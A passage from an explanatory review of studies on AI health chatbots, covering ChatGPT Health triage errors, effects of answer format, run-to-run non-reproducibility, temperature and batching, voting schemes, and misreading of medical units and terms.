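In the vignettes with two acceptable levels, ChatGPT Health departed from its baseline recommendation in 13.3% of responses when a friend or relative played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody did. This is clear evidence that reassurance affected the recommendations, but not that the effect was consistently dangerous. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and 3 of the 480 responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. In the vignettes with a single right answer, reassurance did not increase under-triage. DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls the product "easily persuaded" by friends and family.

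ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with the number of a US suicide and crisis line. The team tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the banner appeared all 16 times when the prompt contained no laboratory results and never when it included normal results, although normal blood tests do not make a suicidal person safer.

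Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In responses to patients with active suicidal thoughts, the alert banner appeared 16 times out of 96 when the patient had mentioned a method and 23 times out of 96 when the patient had not. All 23 came from one scenario. These counts show that the banner was unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to show that it generally appears more often when the risk is lower.

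### Objections to the forced choice

The same reviewer had suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer in its own words and converting the answers to levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a forced choice made the scoring reproducible and required less interpretation. They had not tested any other prompt wording and acknowledged that a letter cannot capture hedged advice. They also argued that their error rates were probably a lower bound, since real patients describe their symptoms less completely than a clinician does.

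OpenAI also objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to DHInsights, the company argues that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which users add context in response to follow-up questions. This is a fair criticism of a test that forbids follow-up questions. But OpenAI's statements included no results from such conversations, and other models have usually done worse when they had to collect the facts themselves than when they received a complete case.

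### One asthma case, two answer formats

Fraile Navarro's team, at Macquarie University in Sydney, ran two studies. The first used 17 scenarios that LLMs had written under a physician's direction. For an asthma attack, the team kept the medical content the same, changed only the answer format, and ran each format 25 times.

| Model | Emergency care, forced letter | Emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
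| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Changing only the answer format moved three of the models from recommending emergency care every time to rarely or never choosing it. But this was a single case, and the pattern did not hold for the original asthma vignette. When the team gave two of the models the symptom-only version with its forced choice, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants and Claude Opus 4.6 in only seven. Requiring a letter answer can therefore worsen a model's triage on one asthma case but not on another.

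The same check suggests that reassurance from a friend or relative can be more dangerous than it was in ChatGPT Health. On the symptom-only ketoacidosis vignette, Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care in all eight variants without such reassurance, but in only one of the eight variants with it.

Across all 17 scenarios, the models scored 70.1% with natural messages and free-text answers, and 63.6% under the exam-style rules. An early version of the paper concluded that the test format, "not model capability", caused the failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues narrowed the title and the claim after their second study produced evidence against the claim.

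### The original cases in four formats

The second study used the 60 original vignettes, but only in the reference version, where the patient is a white man with no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care. The team had an LLM rewrite each one in a patient's voice, aiming to keep the facts unchanged. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Six general-purpose models then answered both wordings in two formats, a forced choice of letter and free text.

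| Wording and answer format | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, forced letter (the exact prompt) | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled when a patient's wording and free-text answers replaced the exact prompt. Requiring the model to answer with a letter prevented most of the missed emergencies here, although it had caused missed emergencies in the first study.

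These results also bear on the argument that tidy vignettes give a lower bound. When the models had to answer with a letter, they did slightly better with the patient's wording than with the original, so informal language alone did not make them worse. But the rewrites kept every fact, and patients often leave facts out, as many did in the Oxford trial. This study did not test the effect of such omissions.

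The instructions before the case also made a large difference. In one further run, the team told models to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition was from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. The two had been only five points apart when the case used the patient's wording and the models had to answer with a letter.

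### "Be seen today" on a four-level scale

Two AI models converted the free-text answers to letters. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. Whenever they scored an answer to one of the four emergencies as under-triage, they gave it a C. None of the answers told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks.

The symptom-only ketoacidosis case shows how this happened. The models typically wrote that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones now and be seen today. They added that the patient should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. The scale has no level between C ("within 24–48 hours") and D ("now"), so the AI judges often recorded C. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

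Advice of this kind is a rule, and the level of care depends on a fact that the model does not yet have:

- If the readings are high, go to the emergency department.
- If you cannot check them, go to the emergency department.
- Otherwise, see a doctor today.

In the version of the vignette with laboratory results, the patient's glucose and ketones are high. A patient with those readings who followed the rule would go to hospital, yet the test could count the advice as a missed emergency. A test that ends after one reply cannot supply the reading. A keyword search suggested that 60% of all free-text answers made more urgent care depend on missing information, and that 37% asked the patient at least one question.

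Scoring does not fully account for the 50% figure, though. A sick patient may misread a conditional plan or fail to carry it out, and participants in the Oxford trial often did not carry correct information from the chatbot's reply into their own decision. The team also collected new answers in each format instead of rescoring the same ones, so, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge, the design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

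Scoring explains less of the result for the symptom-only asthma case, which the models usually rated below D in every format. The dispute over this case is partly medical. The physician who audited the answers, one of the paper's co-authors, did not think emergency care was the only defensible choice for this patient. The three physicians in the original study thought it was, and cited asthma guidelines. The emergency label is harder to defend without the measurements, because they included a raised carbon dioxide level. This disagreement matters a great deal to the headline figure, since the two asthma vignettes account for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors.

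### Where the format takes effect

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same vignettes. A simple classifier could distinguish emergencies from other cases almost perfectly using the activity recorded while the model read the case, whichever answer format followed. The signal was weaker just before the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format matters mainly when the model selects an answer, and less when it interprets the case.

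With the patient's wording, the effect of free text again varied by model, raising the accuracy of the smallest, Gemma 3 4B, by 17 percentage points but lowering that of Gemma 3 12B by 10. These models are much smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, so the same mechanism may not explain ChatGPT Health's errors.

### What each team has shown about ChatGPT Health

The Sydney team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in its region. Instead, it tested general models through their APIs, without the hidden instructions and safety software included in a finished product. Its results therefore provide no evidence about the crisis banner, a feature of ChatGPT Health.

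Fraile Navarro and colleagues did compare their results with ChatGPT Health's published answers. On the 60 reference vignettes, the product scored 80.0%, close to the general models' 81.8% with the exact prompt. It under-triaged one of the four emergencies, and the team argues that its own figures should be compared with this 25%, not with 52%. That is reasonable because it compares like with like, but it makes the product look better than it does across all the variants. ChatGPT Health got the symptom-only asthma case right in only one of 16 variants, and the comparison uses that one.

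A test of another product shows that the forced-choice prompt does not produce a 52% rate by itself. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (2026), Jia, Omar and colleagues gave all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, the tool for clinicians. It under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and none when the prompt included measurements. Reassurance had no detectable effect. OpenEvidence was no better with non-urgent cases, over-triaging 68.0% of them. It declined to choose a level in 65 responses. Two of the researchers also worked on the original study.

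Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, usually chose too low a level of urgency for one asthma case and sometimes did so for ketoacidosis. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that when a model is forced to answer with a letter, its choice can poorly predict what it would tell a patient in its own words. Neither team measured how often ChatGPT Health's advice would keep someone with an emergency away from hospital.

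The format does not always matter this much. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general models on 112 psychiatric vignettes. The models recognised 94.4% of emergencies when they had to choose a triage level and 96.2% when they gave one sentence of advice in their own words. That sentence had to include when to seek care, which left little room for a conditional plan and may explain why the two formats gave similar results. Microsoft, which has its own health chatbot, employs two of the researchers and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

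### Tests that avoid the scoring problem

One way to avoid free text is to use models that assign a probability to each triage level instead of writing a reply. Bontrup (2026) evaluated 16 such models in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*. Their output needs no judge to interpret it, but the best results were modest, with 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correct and 56.1% agreement with an existing triage algorithm on 10,000 real cases. Bontrup concludes that such models should not replace triage systems, though they could shorten the questioning by recognising some emergencies early. Testing these models also cannot show whether a chatbot's written advice is safe.

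Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose keeping the conversation but writing the patient's answers in advance. A question from the model about ketones would get a fixed reading, and the researchers would score the advice that follows. This would allow questions without another LLM playing the patient. Adding a "today" level to the scale would remove much of the remaining ambiguity.

Such a test would need to use ChatGPT Health itself, in all 16 variants. Mount Sinai has said its researchers plan to evaluate updated versions, but no retest appears to have been published by early December 2026. The version they tested in January predates the product's wider release by six months.

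## Non-reproducibility: different answers to the same question

An application can change its answer even when the message stays exactly the same. This fault, non-reproducibility, takes three forms:

- Between runs: a patient sends a message twice within a minute and gets two different replies.
- Between versions: the reply changes over weeks or months because the company has updated or replaced the model.
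- Between copies or settings: the same model replies differently in two places because the hardware, the hidden instructions or other settings differ.

Much of this variation is harmless because it changes the wording but not the advice. Studies that compare replies word for word find far more variation than studies that count how often the decision changes, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

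### How temperature changes the odds

Before choosing the next piece of text, a model gives every candidate a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In the form given by Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, with y for a candidate's score and T for the temperature, it is:

probability of candidate i = exp(yᵢ / T) ÷ sum of exp(yⱼ / T) over all candidates j

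Suppose a model chooses between only two dispositions. It gives "emergency" a score of 2.0 and "see a doctor tomorrow" a score of 1.5. At temperature 1, "emergency" is exp(0.5) = 1.65 times as likely as the alternative. At temperature 0.5, dividing the scores by 0.5 doubles the gap between them, and "emergency" becomes exp(1) = 2.72 times as likely.

| Temperature | "Emergency" | "See a doctor tomorrow" |
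|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 1, two patients who sent this message would get different advice 47% of the time. A real reply consists of many pieces, and the choice of each piece affects the next. If a reply happens to open with "This is probably", the rest is likely to be consistent with that opening.

Developers can't always set the temperature to zero to try to make a model's answers reproducible. GPT-5 does not let users set a temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept the setting when used through Amazon's cloud service to remove identifying details from medical notes.

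### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

Atil and colleagues ran five models ten times each at temperature zero on eight multiple-choice tasks. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a route ends where it began, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. None of the mathematics questions produced identical text in all ten runs. Longer outputs varied more, which is a bad sign for health advice, where replies often run to several paragraphs. The models are old, but the variation comes largely from how companies run models, and that cause still applies.

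Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An LLM performs an enormous number of such additions for each piece of text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the variation comes mainly from batching. A service processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. Different batch sizes change how the software splits up its additions, which changes the rounding. A patient's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although not on what they write. Engineers often blamed the variation on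 parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result every time.

The lab then asked a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 pieces of text, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". At temperature zero the model always picks the candidate with the higher score, so when two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can change the choice. The difference is trivial here, but two levels of care can also have nearly equal scores, and rounding could then change which one the model recommends.

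*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that write a reasoning trace before answering, small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of reasoning and affect accuracy. When D'Amario and colleagues moved small medical models to a second computer with a different graphics card and newer software, the answers shifted significantly while accuracy stayed about the same.

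### Memory, updates and access routes

A patient can type the same message twice and get different answers because some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and add them to later prompts. This is prompt dependence, but it looks like non-reproducibility to a patient who doesn't know that the prompt has changed. The advice should change if the stored fact is medically relevant, for example if a patient who has hit their head takes a blood thinner, but not because of a stored preference for short answers.

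How a model is accessed also matters. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a test of 50 patient questions, each asked three times of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The test compared ChatGPT with the API, which developers use to build a model into their own software, and also included ChatGPT Health for GPT-5.3. Every session was new and had no memory, connected records or personal settings. Even so, the hidden instructions, tools and safeguards may differ between these forms of access. A hospital that tests a model through the API has therefore not tested what patients get from ChatGPT.

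Updates can change which model answers a question. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, so a patient who asked ChatGPT the same question in April and June could have received answers from two different models. Developers may also get a different model from the one they request. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash went to Gemini 3.6 Flash after Google retired the older model.

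Such changes make published results harder to check. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) repeated part of the NYU comparison between general models and specialised tools. GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% on 500 licensing-exam questions, while the NYU team had reported 94.2% from tests four months earlier. The paper attributes the gap to changes in the model. This is plausible, since the gap appeared in two separate samples of questions, but the paper reached this explanation by elimination, and differences in how the two teams ran the test could also have contributed.

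Updates do not always improve a chatbot's answers. After a comparison of chatbots' educational material for patients with chronic obstructive lung disease, the physician Rachana Phadke said that "a newer version is not necessarily a better one" (Hornick, 2026, *ChatGPT generates more consistent, favorable COPD patient education than other AI models*).

### What a 10% error rate means for patients

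Suppose an application chooses between two levels of care and gives the right advice in 90% of its replies to a particular message. Two patients who send that message get different advice whenever one reply is right and the other is wrong:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

If five patients send it, the chance that all five get the right advice is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

These figures assume that every case has the same 90% chance of a correct reply. A second application could also reach 90% accuracy by always answering the same 90% of cases correctly and the other 10% incorrectly. A test that runs each case once can't distinguish the two applications, but they pose different risks. Any patient may get wrong advice from the first, though asking again may expose the error. The second gives the same patients wrong advice however often they ask.

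### Repeated runs in medical tests

Triage decisions can be very stable when a model repeats them. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash assessed a random sample of emergency-department cases twice at temperature zero. Only two of the 499 usable pairs of decisions differed (0.4%), each by one triage level.

Other systems vary more. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested four triage methods ten times each on 50 scenarios. The method that searched the web changed its decision at least once in 13 scenarios (26%). This percentage is not directly comparable with the 0.4%, because a decision has more chances to change over ten runs than over two. But web search may add variation, since a different search can put different passages into the prompt. The paper's proposed system, which works through a clinical guideline step by step, was right in all ten runs for 47 of the 50 scenarios.

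Advice can also change often in individual cases even when the average is low. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues made GPT-5.2 answer their asthma message with a single letter, it chose emergency care in 4 of 25 runs. At that rate, if two patients sent the same message, only one would be told to seek emergency care about 27% of the time.

Some medical studies measure variation in wording more than variation in advice. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked four small open models and GPT-4.1-nano 100 consumer health questions, ten times each at temperature 0.2. The share of replies that matched a model's most common reply was 0.11 to 0.26, where 0.10 would mean that all ten were different. The replies were much more similar in meaning, scoring 0.94 to 0.97 out of 1.

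Buskila concludes that the replies were mostly paraphrases of one another. That is probably right, but the similarity measure is a weak test of it, because a reply can be quite wrong and still score highly. The models' replies scored about 0.85 on the same measure when compared with the reference answers, although an AI judge rated their correctness at only 0.45 to 0.76. Two replies that differ only in whether the patient should stop a medicine might score even higher.

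Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, had three models each write 20 exercise programmes for each of six people, all at temperature zero. All 120 of GPT-4.1's programmes were different texts, compared with 70% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 27.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

Lee also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify how hard the exercise was. For the four people with medical conditions, GPT-4.1 prescribed light aerobic exercise in 67 programmes and moderate exercise in 12. Each person received 20 programmes, more than the total number of moderate ones, so at least one person must have been prescribed both intensities. However, some of the apparent changes may come from inconsistent classification by Claude.

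Variation between rounds can also change which model looks better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and measured the share of claims that the models fully supported with exact quotations. In three identical rounds, GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 78.3% in the main results, above GPT-5.4's first score and below the other two.

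Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to fail. On *PhysicianBench* (2026), where models carry out clinicians' instructions in a patient-record system, GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on only 28% of tasks, and the next-best models on 18%. These tasks are hospital work rather than advice to patients, but a consultation also has many steps. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), earlier medical studies of repeatability scored only single outputs, such as an exam answer or a triage level. In a conversation, a model that asks a different first question may collect different facts and give different advice.

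### HealthBench and the worst of several replies

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, includes a worst-case score to measure this problem. It grades several replies to each conversation against criteria written by physicians and counts only the lowest score. If three replies to a patient score 70, 65 and 30, their average is 55 but the worst-case score is 30. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that scores on HealthBench fell by a third in the worst case, and that models were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. These results are for 2025 models, and a low score does not always mean dangerous advice, because a reply can lose points for leaving out something useful.

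More recent HealthBench results are mostly averages, which depend heavily on which part of the benchmark researchers use. In the study that repeated the NYU tests, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5 on the full benchmark and 90.9 on the Consensus subset, which has fewer criteria for each reply. The paper concludes that the 88.0% the NYU team reported came from this easier subset. The benchmark's own model answers scored only about 47 on the full set, so the 46.5 is less alarming than it looks.

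In November 2026, the InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026) dropped HealthBench from its medical index because the benchmark no longer distinguished well between models. It kept HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians, and ran each of its 525 cases eight times. The index averages the eight grades, so a model that occasionally gives a very poor reply can still score well.

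*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that HealthBench's score for context combines asking for clarification with adapting to the user's role, region and earlier messages, so it does not isolate the skill of asking questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant improved substantially on GPT-5.3 Instant across a combined set of health tests, but that result is even less specific to this skill. Handler and colleagues provide more specific evidence, having found premature answers to vague HealthBench questions.

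### Newer models on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests the consistency of current models, though not on medicine. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. The team ran every question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer correctly four times out of four.

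| Model | One run | Four runs of the same question | Four runs of all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one run but averaged 86% on the strictest measure, mainly because it requires 16 correct answers across four different questions. Repetition alone explains little of the drop, because the same models scored 94% to 98% when they had to answer a single question correctly four times. Run-to-run variation on easy questions is now small for these models but still large for GPT-6 Luna, the kind of cheaper model a developer might choose.

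If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of answering each question correctly in every run, it would get only 70% of questions right in all 16 runs. It got 92.4% right in all 16, so most of its errors must fall on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed in all six runs and half to questions that it failed in only some of them.

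These results may not carry over to health advice. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and such errors matter less for a patient who types a question than for one who uploads a photo of a rash. The exam also has clear right answers, while a patient's symptoms may fall between two levels of care, where small variations are most likely to change the advice.

### Doctors also disagree

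Doctors are inconsistent too, so a common objection is that it is unfair to demand identical answers from a chatbot. In the rewording experiment by Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, individual physicians matched a panel's majority view on 90.5% of the original cases. If physicians departed from the panel independently of one another, two of them would disagree on about 17% of cases. The real figure may be lower, because doctors tend to disagree about the same difficult cases.

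Examiners who assess doctors also vary when they judge the same performance. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical exam in which the examiner's strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. It also cites evidence that people who mark written work disagree with their own earlier marks. Marking an exam differs from deciding whether a patient needs an ambulance, and none of these figures measures how often a doctor would give the same patient different advice on another day.

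*EQUITRIAGE* suggests that a model at temperature zero can give the same answer on repeated runs far more often than doctors agree with each other. But agreement between doctors involves different people, so the closer equivalent is agreement between different models.

Inconsistency also has different effects in a chatbot than among doctors, because a patient who wants reassurance can resend a question in seconds. In the temperature example, where each reply has a 38% chance of being "see a doctor tomorrow", someone who asks up to three times has a 76% chance of getting that answer at least once. Getting three opinions from doctors takes much longer, and each doctor can ask what the others said.

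### Consistent but wrong

A more consistent application is not necessarily safer. Suppose the two scores in the temperature example are reversed, so that "see a doctor tomorrow" has 2.0 and "emergency" has 1.5, and the patient is having an emergency. At temperature 1, the application gives the right advice 38% of the time, but this percentage approaches zero as the temperature approaches zero.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how often models give different answers to the same general-knowledge question. They asked each question ten times and counted a model as consistent if it gave the same answer at least nine times. At a low temperature, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of questions, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. Its average error rate was 19.5%, so it repeated nearly all its mistakes.

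Tests on medical questions show the same pattern. D'Amario and colleagues ran small medical models ten times on questions about hormone disorders in children and found that high consistency did not indicate a correct answer. In the *ALLMTS* tests, a model that read the relevant guideline as a whole was almost as consistent as the system that followed it step by step (0.970 against 0.974). But it was right in all ten runs for 43 scenarios, compared with 47 for the step-by-step system, and in one scenario it was wrong every time.

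### Fixed versions, batch-independent computation and voting

Developers can reduce variation over time by using a fixed version of a model and testing any replacement before patients use it. They then know which faults to expect, but improvements arrive later. This works only as long as the supplier keeps the version available, and Buskila warns that commercial models may change without notice. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has more control.

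Batch-independent computation removes the variation caused by how busy a service is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 of its Feynman texts were then identical, but a test that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, software for running LLMs, adopted the method. The method would help investigators reproduce a harmful reply if they had the full prompt and the same model and software, but it would not make the advice less sensitive to rewording.

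Voting can reduce random errors without changing the model. The application generates several replies, converts each into a level of care, and uses the most common level. With two options and five independent runs, the majority is right whenever at least three runs are right.

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
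| 40% | 32% |

Voting across runs helps when the model is usually right about a case, but when it is usually wrong, voting makes the error more frequent, much as a lower temperature does. When GPT-5.2 answered the asthma message with a letter, it chose emergency care in 16% of runs. A majority vote over five runs would have chosen it only about 3% of the time.

A more cautious rule is to follow the most urgent of the five replies. If each run recognises an emergency 40% of the time, at least one of five does so 92% of the time. But if each run also has a 10% chance of wrongly recommending emergency care for a mild complaint, the rule would send 41% of patients with mild complaints to hospital.

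The application could instead ask another question or refer the patient to a person when its answers differ between runs. This works better for models whose answers vary a lot. In the tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was right 59% of the time overall but 81% of the time on questions it answered consistently, so inconsistent answers were a useful warning. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was right 80.5% of the time overall and 81% when consistent. Its answers rarely varied, so repeating a question would have exposed very few of its mistakes.

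## Misunderstanding medical terms, numbers and records

A model misunderstands a message or document when it takes the wrong facts from it. It can misread the same fact in every run and so repeat the same mistake. Suppose a patient writes, "I had a blood clot in 2019 and stopped apixaban last year. Now my calf is swollen." The model has misunderstood the message if its reply assumes the patient still takes apixaban, a drug that prevents clots.

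Three other faults can look like misunderstanding. If the reply mentions a kidney disease that the patient never reported, the fault is an invented fact. If it repeats the history correctly but treats apixaban as a painkiller, the fault is a lack of knowledge. If it gets all of this right but doesn't consider a new clot, the fault is poor reasoning. Busch and colleagues coded invented facts separately from misunderstanding. Of their 89 studies, 38 reported invented facts and seven reported misunderstanding, with some reporting both.

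### The restatement test

A tester can check whether a model has misread a case by asking it to restate the facts. If the patient has stopped taking apixaban but the model lists it as a current medication, the model has misread the case. If the model restates the facts correctly but still gives wrong advice, the error occurred at a later step.

The model has to restate the record in its own words, because copying "7.0" from a lab report doesn't show which unit it has assumed. A tester can ask for every number with its unit, every event with its date and every illness with the name of the person who has it. Asking for this before the advice may make the model read more carefully than it normally would, and asking afterwards lets the advice influence the restatement. Testers can avoid both problems by requesting the restatement and the advice in separate conversations, repeated several times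 because the model's reading may vary between runs.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) similarly separates errors in medical calculations. Its check for unit errors does not depend on whether the model chose the right formula, copied the right value or did the arithmetic correctly. One of its examples is a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 134 µmol/L, which equals about 1.5 mg/dL. A model that puts 134 into a formula that uses mg/dL, without converting it, overstates the level almost 90-fold even if its arithmetic is correct.

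### Common ways to misread a case

| Type | Message or record | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and generic names | "I took Tylenol and acetaminophen" | Two different drugs, when it is a double dose of one |
| Abbreviation | "History of MS" | Multiple sclerosis, when the doctor meant mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve |
| Negation | "No chest pain" | Chest pain |
| Reference range | Haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL in a man | Normal, because it would be normal in a woman |
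| Order of events | "I stopped warfarin, then hit my head" | The patient was on a blood thinner when the injury happened |
| Family history | "My mother had breast cancer at 42" | The patient had breast cancer |
| Everyday wording | "The pain is chronic", meaning severe | The pain has lasted for months |

Reference ranges are especially easy to get wrong because they can differ between laboratories as well as between patients. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) notes that lab reports often contain information that depends on the method or instrument, and lists inaccurate reference information among the errors LLMs make. The range printed on the patient's report is therefore a better guide than one the model generates from its training.

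Patients can also misunderstand a clinical phrase by taking it in its everyday sense. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) gives the example of "comfort care", which can stand for a series of clinical and ethical judgements. A family may think it means extra pillows, when the doctors mean that they will relieve symptoms and no longer try to cure the disease. An application that only simplifies the words could leave the family with the wrong idea.

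### One glucose value, two units

Suppose a patient writes, "My fasting sugar came back as 7.0. Is that bad?" Laboratories in the United States report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while those in Britain and Australia use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). To convert:

glucose in mg/dL = glucose in mmol/L × 18

*LLM-Based Support for Diabetes Diagnosis* (2025) gives the American Diabetes Association's thresholds. A fasting glucose level of 126 mg/dL or more indicates diabetes, and 100 to 125 mg/dL indicates prediabetes.

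| Unit assumed | Value in the other unit | Meaning | Suitable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmol/L | 126 mg/dL | Exactly at the threshold for diabetes | See a doctor soon and repeat the test |
| mg/dL | 0.39 mmol/L | Life-threateningly low | Call an ambulance |

Someone with a glucose of 7.0 mg/dL would almost certainly be too ill to type a question, so an application should treat mmol/L as the likely unit. It should still check, because the patient may have eaten before the test, in which case 7.0 mmol/L could be normal, or may be quoting HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months. An HbA1c of 7.0% is above the 6.5% threshold for diabetes, and a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L is also in the diabetic range.

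A blood glucose reading of 25 is plausible in either mg/dL or mmol/L, so the number alone doesn't reveal the unit. In mg/dL it is dangerously low and the patient needs sugar at once. In mmol/L it equals 450 mg/dL, which is dangerously high, and sugar would make it worse. Hussain and Grundy (2025), in *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*, found that ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4 assumed mg/dL without asking. In one reply, ChatGPT-4 mistook a critically high level for a low one. When the patient gives no unit, the model's first fault is in dialogue, because it should have asked for the unit. If the patient had written "25 mmol/L" and received the same reply, the model would clearly have misread the reading.

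### Early observations, from 2022 and 2023

Three of the seven studies that Busch and colleagues coded for misunderstanding show how varied the category is. These three tested chatbots from the first months after ChatGPT's release, so their error rates are out of date.

In *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow*, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT simplify three fictitious radiology reports 15 times each in December 2022. Fifteen radiologists each checked one version of every report. They marked incorrect passages in 23 of the 45 texts (51%) and listed potentially harmful conclusions for 16 (36%), although most agreed overall that the texts were factually correct.

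Several errors were plain misreadings. ChatGPT often read "DD", short for differential diagnosis, as introducing a final diagnosis, and so told the patient that a mass was a brain cancer when the report listed this only as a possibility. It reworded "no evidence of recurrence or new lymph node metastases" to say that lymph nodes "might have cancer". The prompt asked for an explanation suitable for a child, which may explain vague words such as "spots" for metastases but does not explain the reversed finding.

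Lahat, Shachar and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of a Large Language Model*, asked ChatGPT 110 real patients' questions about digestive health. ChatGPT did not recognise the term in six of the 45 questions about diagnostic tests. These six answers scored zero for accuracy and lowered the average from about 4.3 out of 5 to 3.7. Lahat and colleagues suggest that acronyms may have caused difficulty. Failing to recognise a term is usually safer than confidently mistaking it for another, because the patient can see that something is wrong.

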